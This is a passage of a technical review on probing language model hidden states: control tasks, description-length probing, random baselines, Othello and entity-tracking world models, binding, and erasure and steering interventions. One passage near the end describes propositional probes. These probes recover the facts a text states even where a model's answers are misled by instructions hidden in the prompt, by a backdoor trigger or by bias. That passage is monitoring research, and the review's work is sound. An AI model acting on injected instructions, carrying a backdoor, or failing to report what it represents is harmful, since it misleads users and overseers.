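However, selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model. A probe that can memorize random labels may not have memorized the real ones. High accuracy on random labels also depends partly on the hidden states, which have to identify the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probing method based on prompts. The method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones, so it ranked worst by selectivity among the methods compared. A comparison with randomly initialized models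 had suggested the opposite.

A control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images, gave each example its own random label. Probes trained on these labels stayed at chance (about 48 percent), while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99 percent. But no probe can predict random labels for unseen examples better than chance, so this control doesn't show that the real probes found the intended property rather than some other difference between the two groups.

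*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison between a probe for politically sensitive prompts and probes trained on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If the unrelated probes do equally well, a high score on political prompts is not evidence that training has given the model a special representation of those prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to account for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning steps will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. The control therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls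 on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain the results.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The better a probe predicts the labels, the shorter the message the sender needs to transmit them. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5, about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, and about 6.6 bits if p is 0.01.

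The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to include it in the message length. The variational code adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending the weights by having the sender transmit a small batch of labels, on which both sides train the same probe. They then use that probe to compress the next, larger batch. The whole message is short if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples.

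This measure gives the right result in a case where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers predicts random labels more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3 against 93.7 percent). This makes sense because the vectors identify each word perfectly but don't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. But the variational code is 267 kilobits long for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. On ELMo's first contextual layer the difference is larger, with 470 kilobits for the random labels and 85 for the real ones. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For that contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

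Description length is also less sensitive than accuracy to arbitrary choices, such as the probe's design. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the context-free vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

### Untrained networks and word counts

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether the model learned to represent the property. Probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes for parts of speech were 91.3 percent accurate on the word vectors alone, 95.7 percent on the random network and 97.8 percent on the trained one. Most of the improvement over the word vectors therefore didn't require training the layers above them. Random layers still mix in information about neighbouring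 words, and a probe can learn to use it.

Description length separates the networks more clearly here too, at 273 kilobits for the random network and 209 for the trained one, but it isn't always reliable. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter on the random network than on the trained network's second layer (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), although the online code was shorter on the trained network.

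*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is the wrong baseline for this reason, since it can't separate structure the model computed from structure already in the input. In one of its tests, a linear probe for locations still reached an R² of about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through randomized transformer layers. The trained layers did clearly better, but someone who compared them only with guessing would have credited them with the whole score.

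*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a random-weight baseline produces false positives. It looks for interpretable features directly in the entries of hidden states, without training a probe, and counts a feature as discoverable if it scores at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. With random weights, none of the 175 features were discoverable in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 were in Mistral 7B. Average scores on the random models were still above chance, between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes this to similarities between input vectors that survive random layers.

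Simple text baselines take even less computation. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes, which detects moral content, to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. Text baselines, like Barenholtz's static word vectors, show what a probe could get from the words alone. An untrained network can't show this if its word vectors are also random, because it then lacks the information in ordinary word statistics.

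### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If the question is how much information a hidden state R contains about a property T, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

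H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that has the hidden state. A real probe never predicts better than the ideal one, so subtracting its average error in bits from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information in the state. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.3 bits then shows that the state contains at least 0.7 bits, and a better probe with an error of 0.1 bits raises the bound to 0.9. Restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

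Pimentel and colleagues still use a baseline, measuring how much more information the hidden state provides than the word's identity does. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent. Parts of speech are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses context, since a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

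Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, provided no two sentences give the same states. No layer can add any, and a perfect probe would give the same result for the raw text as for the best language model. They are right about how to measure information, but the amount of information can't be what makes hidden states interesting. Training can change how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a formal definition of that ease.

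Any such definition has to limit the probe's form, its size or the amount of training data. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because attention and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so a linearly decodable property is easy for the next layer to extract. But the blocks also contain nonlinear steps, and a model could use information that no linear probe recovers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, used probes on GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states, taken before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would solve a problem. With the model set to reason at length, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and a linear one 0.64. The extra accuracy could mean that the model stores the signal in a nonlinear form or that the nonlinear probe is better at estimating difficulty, and probe scores alone can't show which.

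### Texts unlike the training data

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples, so they share its accidental correlations. If a probe for French has partly learned to detect maleness, as in Park and colleagues' example, it will still score well on held-out texts from that dataset. Testing the probe on texts from other sources exposes the mistake.

Probe results vary widely. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes trained to estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. Their performance dropped by 37.9 percent on collections of texts outside the training data, apparently because they had relied on cues such as topic and language. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.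 Probes for whether a statement is true have failed even on negation, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

Grammaticality is a more encouraging case. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical error and tested them on other kinds and other datasets. Excluding tests on the same kind of error lowered the share of successful probes by only 2 to 4 percent on average. Accuracy was still higher on the same kind of error, by 14.0 percent when the probes used the critical region of the sentence and by 6.64 percent when they used the final region. The probes seem to detect something general about grammaticality as well as cues specific to each error, and the general part is easier to extract at the end of the sentence.

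## Recovering the situation a text describes

Parts of speech and grammaticality are properties of the text itself. The situation a text describes is harder to recover, because it can change in ways the text never mentions. If a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, and a later sentence in which someone takes an apple out of it makes no sense. A model that kept track of the chest's contents would therefore predict the rest of the story better.

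Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, use this example and look for signs that language models do keep track. They present their results as an empirical response to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that models trained only on text have no access to the world it describes and so can't represent meaning.

### Beakers and chests

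Li, Nye and Andreas borrow from linguistics the idea of an information state, which is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A statement counts as true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After "The only thing in the chest is an old key", it is false that the chest contains an apple, but unknown whether someone has eaten the apple.

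The experiments used two collections of text. Each Alchemy text describes the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld consists of simple text adventure games with doors, containers and objects to pick up. The models, BART and T5, were pretrained on general text and then trained further on one of the two collections. Both have an encoder that reads in both directions, so the hidden states at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later.

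For each beaker, the probe takes h, the average hidden state over the words that first describe it. The same encoder turns a candidate fact, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", into a vector p. The score of that fact is

score = p · (W h)

and the fact with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training adjusts only the matrix W. For TextWorld, a similar probe labels each fact as true, false or unknown. In the table, an object counts as correct only if every fact about it is correct, and a whole state only if every object in it is.

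| Method | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one object | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

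The probe's 75.5 percent accuracy on single beakers is only 12.8 points above the 62.7 percent that someone would get by ignoring all the instructions. Accuracy on whole states is better evidence because simple guesses almost never get a whole state right. But the probe fails on nearly half of the TextWorld states and most of the Alchemy states, although most people would find these simple situations easy to work out.

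Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the hidden states. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. In the hidden states for the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. No text had produced this combination, but if the hidden states for each description encode the current contents of its beaker, both beakers should now be represented as empty. T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts.

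This partly answers the objection in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) that a model need not use the information a probe extracts. The paper also reports that a test based on the model's own predictions contradicted the results of Li, Nye and Andreas. Adding explicit descriptions of the state to the training text made the model better at predicting both the state and the text, so ordinary training must have left much room for improvement.

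The original result also has a more modest reading. In *Language Models as World Models*, a recorded talk, Andreas (2024) himself raised the possibility that a model just collects everything the text has said about each object. He said this was probably true, and that the representations mostly keep the most recent text about an object, along with its implications. He added that they are still structured, tied to particular objects and involved in what the model writes. A record of what was said about each object is weaker than a simulation of the scene, but it would be enough for many stories.

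### A board game learned from lists of moves

With ordinary text, it is hard to rule out that a model has picked up the answer from familiar phrases. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer only on moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's colour, and every move must flip at least one disc. The board starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

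The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each of these squares. Each game was a sequence such as "D3, C5, …", without colours, a board or any rules. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

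The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, and a disc can change colour many times after it is played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent they mislabelled on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7 percent at the best layer. On the untrained network they did barely better than linear probes, so they couldn't have worked out the board from the moves by themselves. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

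The second conclusion was wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but changed the probes' labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player at that step of the game.

| Probe | First-layer input | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | Best |
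|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

(The linear figures for black and white are a little lower than in the first study, but both papers agree that they are poor.)

A small calculation explains why the choice of labels matters so much. Write m = 1 for a disc that is "mine" and m = −1 for one that is "yours", and t = 1 when the player is black and t = −1 when the player is white. Then the disc is black exactly when

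m × t = 1

which is the case for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). As with the lamp and its two switches, a linear probe can't work this out even if m and t are each perfectly easy to read, but a probe with one hidden layer can. The 75 percent also makes sense. About 53 percent of the squares in the first study's data were empty, so a probe that recognized empty squares and tossed a coin for the others would be right about 76 percent of the time.

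"Mine" and "yours" are more useful categories to the model than disc colours, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, as one would expect if the model distinguishes between the two players' moves.

A failed probe may mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give an example from physics. Suppose a model of the physical world had a unit whose value was the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. But a researcher who tries enough definitions of a concept may find one that fits by accident. A definition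 is more convincing if researchers can also use it to control the model.

### Editing the board

Both groups tested this by changing one square in the model's internal representation of the board and checking whether its predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the new board. For a position with n legal moves, they took the model's top n predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

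Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the output of their nonlinear probe matched the new board, and repeated this in each layer from a chosen one onwards. This cut the average number of errors in the model's predictions, relative to the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards can't have occurred in training, so the model can't have memorized which moves go with them.

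With the right concept, a much simpler edit does the same job. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for its square to the hidden state in each layer:

x′ = x + α d

This left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. Here the measurement and intervention versions of the linear representation hypothesis agree in the middle of a network, where the proofs about the last layer don't apply.

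### Who lives where

An Othello model has a separate direction for the state of each square. A language model can't quite do the same, because a text can introduce any number of people, places and things in any combination. A probe might find the concepts Ann, Bob, Rome and Oslo active after "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo", and it would find the same four after "Ann lives in Oslo, Bob lives in Rome". So you can't tell who lives where from a list of active concepts, or from the sum of their vectors, which is the same in any order. Working out which attribute goes with which person or object is called the binding problem.

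Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models solve it by adding matching labels to the hidden states:

state at "Ann" = Ann + a₁
state at "Rome" = Rome + c₁
state at "Bob" = Bob + a₂
state at "Oslo" = Oslo + c₂

The labels a₁ and c₁ mark whichever pair comes first, here Ann and Rome, and a₂ and c₂ mark the second. To answer where Bob lives, the model selects the city whose label matches Bob's.

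Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand without naming either city. The model had to name the city where one of them lives. They estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging the hidden states of second countries over 500 samples and subtracting the same average for first countries. The countries vary from text to text, so their contributions should largely cancel, leaving the difference between the labels. They then added this difference to the state for France and subtracted it from the state for Thailand. If the hypothesis is right, this swaps the two countries' labels, and the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

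| Edit | Correct about Alice, by the original text | Correct about Bob, by the original text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most persuasive. Either edit alone reverses the answers, but making both restores the original answers. If the edits had merely damaged the hidden states, making both should have been worse than making one. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

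The labels also work across tasks. Using texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original task's labels with labels from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy and labels from a task about fruit gave 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the original labels. The mechanism was more reliable in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model instead attached the attribute directly to the entity. Tang, Zhao and colleagues report in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) that Gur-Arieh and others later found that the labels themselves combine at least three mechanisms, whose mix varies with the context.

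A probe that can recover which concepts go together, as well as the concepts themselves, can produce whole statements. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) aim to extract WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) for a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." They trained their probes on simple sentences from templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations of the same facts. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on particular wordings, although they can detect only the relations and properties that the researchers chose in advance.

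The extracted statements still matched the text in three settings where the model's answers didn't: instructions hidden in the prompt, a backdoor (a trigger that training has linked to bad behaviour), and gender bias. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent the situation correctly and then fail to report it. That may be right, but some of the agreement could be automatic. In a forward-only model, the hidden states for "Greg is a nurse" can't depend on later text, so a misleading instruction after those words can't affect them. The probe may still be useful for catching a wrong answer, but a faithful record of the earlier text can exist without the model using it.

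### Places and dates again

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to recover locations and dates from Llama-2, but the inputs contained only a name, so the probes don't test whether the situation a text describes can be recovered. Lee and colleagues report that the accuracy of these probes levels off about halfway through the network, which would fit with early layers combining the tokens of a name and retrieving facts about what it names.

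Barenholtz's static vectors came close enough to suggest that much of this is the kind of word knowledge found in a static table. Whatever Llama-2 adds is still stored knowledge about a name, not a representation of a current situation. Testing for such a representation would require texts in which something changes location, such as a story about a ship that leaves Lisbon and arrives in Recife, and a probe that gives the ship's position at each point in the story.

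### Is a decodable map a world model?

People who say that a language model has a "world model" usually mean that it has one coherent representation, which it updates after each event and uses to make predictions. A probe that accurately recovers a map or a board doesn't establish this. The model could represent the board accurately without using it, or use it in some positions and a collection of shortcuts in others.

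*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of the Othello model. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from its only layer about as well as from the first layer of the larger models, but editing the model's representation of the board did not change its moves accordingly. In a four-layer model, the edits worked about as well as in the full model.

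The full model doesn't always need its board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. If the model worked out its moves from the board, the board should be correct first. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the probes only had to get the squares that make each move legal right. This is probably because few squares are still empty late in the game and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The model seems to have several ways of finding legal moves, at least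 one of which involves the board.

Defenders of the world-model reading have extended the evidence to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy at matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and find that the models learned similar features. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one small network, but it doesn't show whether the models use it consistently. The edits to impossible boards are a better reply, because the model had to apply something like the rules to a position outside its training data.

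Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the board completely, and the model has to predict which moves are legal after each one, so tracking the whole board helps at every step. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, argue that probing is most informative in settings like this, where researchers know exactly what process generated the text and can test whether the model has learned its hidden variables. They found strong evidence that a model had learned the hidden variables behind texts about navigating a grid. Nobody has such an exact description of the process behind ordinary text, and most sentences depend on only a small part of the situation.

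### Boxes, and what a model does before the question

Tang and colleagues tested models on short texts in ordinary English that require keeping track of where objects are. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. They did most of their analysis on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained largely on computer code, and ran further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

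If the model kept a running record of all the boxes, a probe at the end of the text should be able to identify each object's location. For objects the text had mentioned, such probes were right less than 30 percent of the time (chance is about 12 percent). Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90 percent of the time (chance is about 50 percent). Probes for whether the text had mentioned an object at all also did well. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from earlier positions once it is clear which box matters, rather than updating a record of all the boxes throughout the text.

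They also considered whether the model processes the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers and probes for its final contents in later ones. They found no such progression, so the model apparently combines all the changes at once.

The Othello result is a reason for caution about a failed probe, since the model may track the boxes in terms that nobody has thought to look for. The failure also doesn't contradict the beaker result, because BART and T5 can update the description of a beaker after reading the rest of the text, while a forward-only model can't revise an earlier position. But Tang and colleagues have a second kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on the probes for all the boxes.

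The researchers studied how the model handles the removal of an object from a box. Its hidden states carry a kind of "removed" tag, which probes can detect at both the word for the object and the number of the box. When they erased the tag at the object in an early layer, the model went back to listing the object among the contents. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect. So the tag that affects the model's answer records that the object is gone, but not which box it left. This shortcut always works in the original test because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

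It should fail when the box does matter, so Tang and colleagues wrote new texts to test this. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

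The first row is perhaps an unfair test, since the instruction makes no sense and a person might also wonder what happened to the hat. The two pills are a better test because the text is clear, so a model with a coherent record of the boxes should not lose the second pill.

Llama-3.1-70B does better throughout and handles the returning peach almost perfectly, so these failures may well become rarer still in more capable models. Letting a model write out intermediate steps should also help, because each step covers less text, and Tang and colleagues found that the tag at the box number weakens as the list of instructions gets longer. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag at the object brought back the missing pill in 73 percent of the failed cases, which supports their account of what went wrong. It brought back the peach in only 24 percent, because the model also has to register that the peach returned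 after it was removed, and erasing a tag can't provide that order.

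## Information the model uses: tests by intervention

Probes found CodeLlama's "removed" tag at two positions. Erasing it at one position brought the object back, but erasing it at the other did not. Lee and colleagues separate claims about how a representation forms, which a probe can test, from claims about what the rest of the network does with it. By their definition, a model uses a representation if replacing it produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, changing the representation of a singular subject into that of a plural one should make the model predict "are" where it would have predicted "is". A drop in performance isn't enough, because scrambling the hidden states makes most models worse.

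A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. In the last layer of BERT, a linear probe detects where phrases begin with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information from that layer doesn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Linear probes of the Othello model were poor at telling black discs from white ones, although editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

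### Adding a direction

The simplest edit, known as steering, adds a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state, as Nanda and colleagues did in the Othello model:

h′ = h + αv

For example, v might be the average difference between hidden states for French and English texts, with α setting the strength of the edit.

Steering always changes the score of a probe that uses the same direction. As Lee and colleagues show,

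h′ · v = h · v + α‖v‖²

With h = (3, 0), v = (1, 2) and α = 1, adding αv to h raises the score h · v from 3 to 8. The score would rise even if the model ignored the direction v, so only a change in the model's output is evidence that the model uses it.

Steering a model by adding a vector to its hidden state gives limited evidence that the model uses information already there. In the last layer, adding αv to the hidden state h changes the score of a token with output word vector u from h · u to h · u + α(v · u). The added term doesn't depend on h, so a vector that raises the scores of French words makes the output more French whether or not h contained anything about language. Steering shows that the rest of the network responds to a direction, but researchers have to remove or replace existing information to test whether the model relies on it.

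### Erasing a subspace

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states one at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. They began by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, one can remove the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

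For h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3, so the edited state is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with w is 0, so the probe gets no information from it. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researchers trained a new probe on the edited states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

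Removing many directions can reduce a model's accuracy regardless of what they represent, so one control removed the same number of random directions. A second control gave the correct labels back to the model as extra vectors and retrained the part of the model that follows the edit. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the earlier drop.

Before any edit, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly. This is so high because the words themselves were visible in the text.

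| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
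| Types of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

(Some figures in the last column exceed 94 percent because the labels and the retraining help even an unedited model, by 3 to 4 points.)

Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy at predicting words by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did not lower it. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy on a property had no significant correlation with how much the model's accuracy fell when that property was erased.

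Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but the evidence for this is weaker. By the paper's own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses a property if removing random directions does about as much damage as removing the property. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing grammatical relations. When they repeated the experiment with each word hidden, which is closer to how BERT learns, the model predicted exactly 4.67 percent of words correctly after either kind of removal.

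The result for parts of speech held up when the researchers hid the words. Erasing information about the 12 types lowered accuracy from 57 to 33 percent, while random removal lowered it only to 55 percent. The kinds of mistakes are more convincing than the overall drop. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" or "say" instead of "of". One would expect these mistakes from a model that has lost information about what kind of word belongs in the gap.

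Probes often read information most accurately in a different layer from the one where it mattered most. With the words hidden, erasing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. Phrase boundaries mattered somewhat in the middle layers, so BERT may use them there but not by the last layer. The claim that BERT doesn't use them therefore applies only to the last layer.

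The method also erases only information that linear probes can detect. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers must have rebuilt much of the information from what the edit left behind.

### How well the edits work

An edit should change the target property completely and leave everything else alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well edits to BERT met both requirements. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to supply "locks" or "lock". The verb agrees with "boy", not the nearer noun "keys". A good edit would make the subject plural in the hidden state without affecting the grammatical number of the nearer noun.

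To check this, the researchers trained two further probes on separate data. Completeness measures how close the edit brings the first probe to the intended answer. If the subject should now be plural and the probe gives that a probability of 90 percent, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's measure, is 1 minus the change in the second probe's probabilities, as a share of the largest possible change. The two combine into a single score:

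reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This formula gives a low score if either number is low, so an edit that does nothing scores low even though it is perfectly selective. The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the state to the other side of the linear probes' boundaries (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
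| Adjust the state to change a nonlinear probe's answer (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erase the property, as in amnesic probing (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erase the smallest subspace that will do (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same trained probes, so the difference comes from how each method uses them. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the verb from 98.6 percent to nearly zero. The model almost always chose the verb form for the opposite number, as expected if it uses the subject's number.

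These results may understate how well erasure works. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces a hidden state without grammatical number. The probes used to check the erasure were therefore never trained on such a state, and Canby and colleagues suggest that this could explain the low completeness. Erasure also puts the model in a state that no text produces, so its response may not show how it handles ordinary text.

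Completeness and selectivity also depend on what the checking probes can detect, so they don't avoid the problems of probing. The ranking of methods changes with depth, and no method was reliable in every layer. In layers 1 to 9, the edits based on nonlinear probes were more reliable than AlterRep. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer edit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, with higher reliability than AlterRep and FGSM on nearly all of its tests.

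### Swapping a subspace between two texts

An intervention can avoid creating a state with no grammatical number by taking the new value from another text. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this with a method called distributed alignment search to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm.

The text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would record whether the first or second name is repeated, in this case the second, and then output the other name. In a text about Tom and Ben where Tom is repeated, it would record "first" and output "Ben". Copying only that recorded value into the algorithm's run on the first text changes the output to "Kristi". "Kristi" is not the answer to either text, so a network that outputs it after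 the same swap can't simply have copied the second text's answer.

In the network, the swap is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π) R h_base + Π R h_source]

Here h_base is the hidden state for the text being continued, and h_source is the hidden state at the same layer for the other text. The matrix R rotates both states so that, if the hypothesis is right, the recorded value occupies a few coordinates of its own. The matrix Π keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so I − Π does the opposite of Π. The sum therefore takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and Rᵀ then undoes the rotation.

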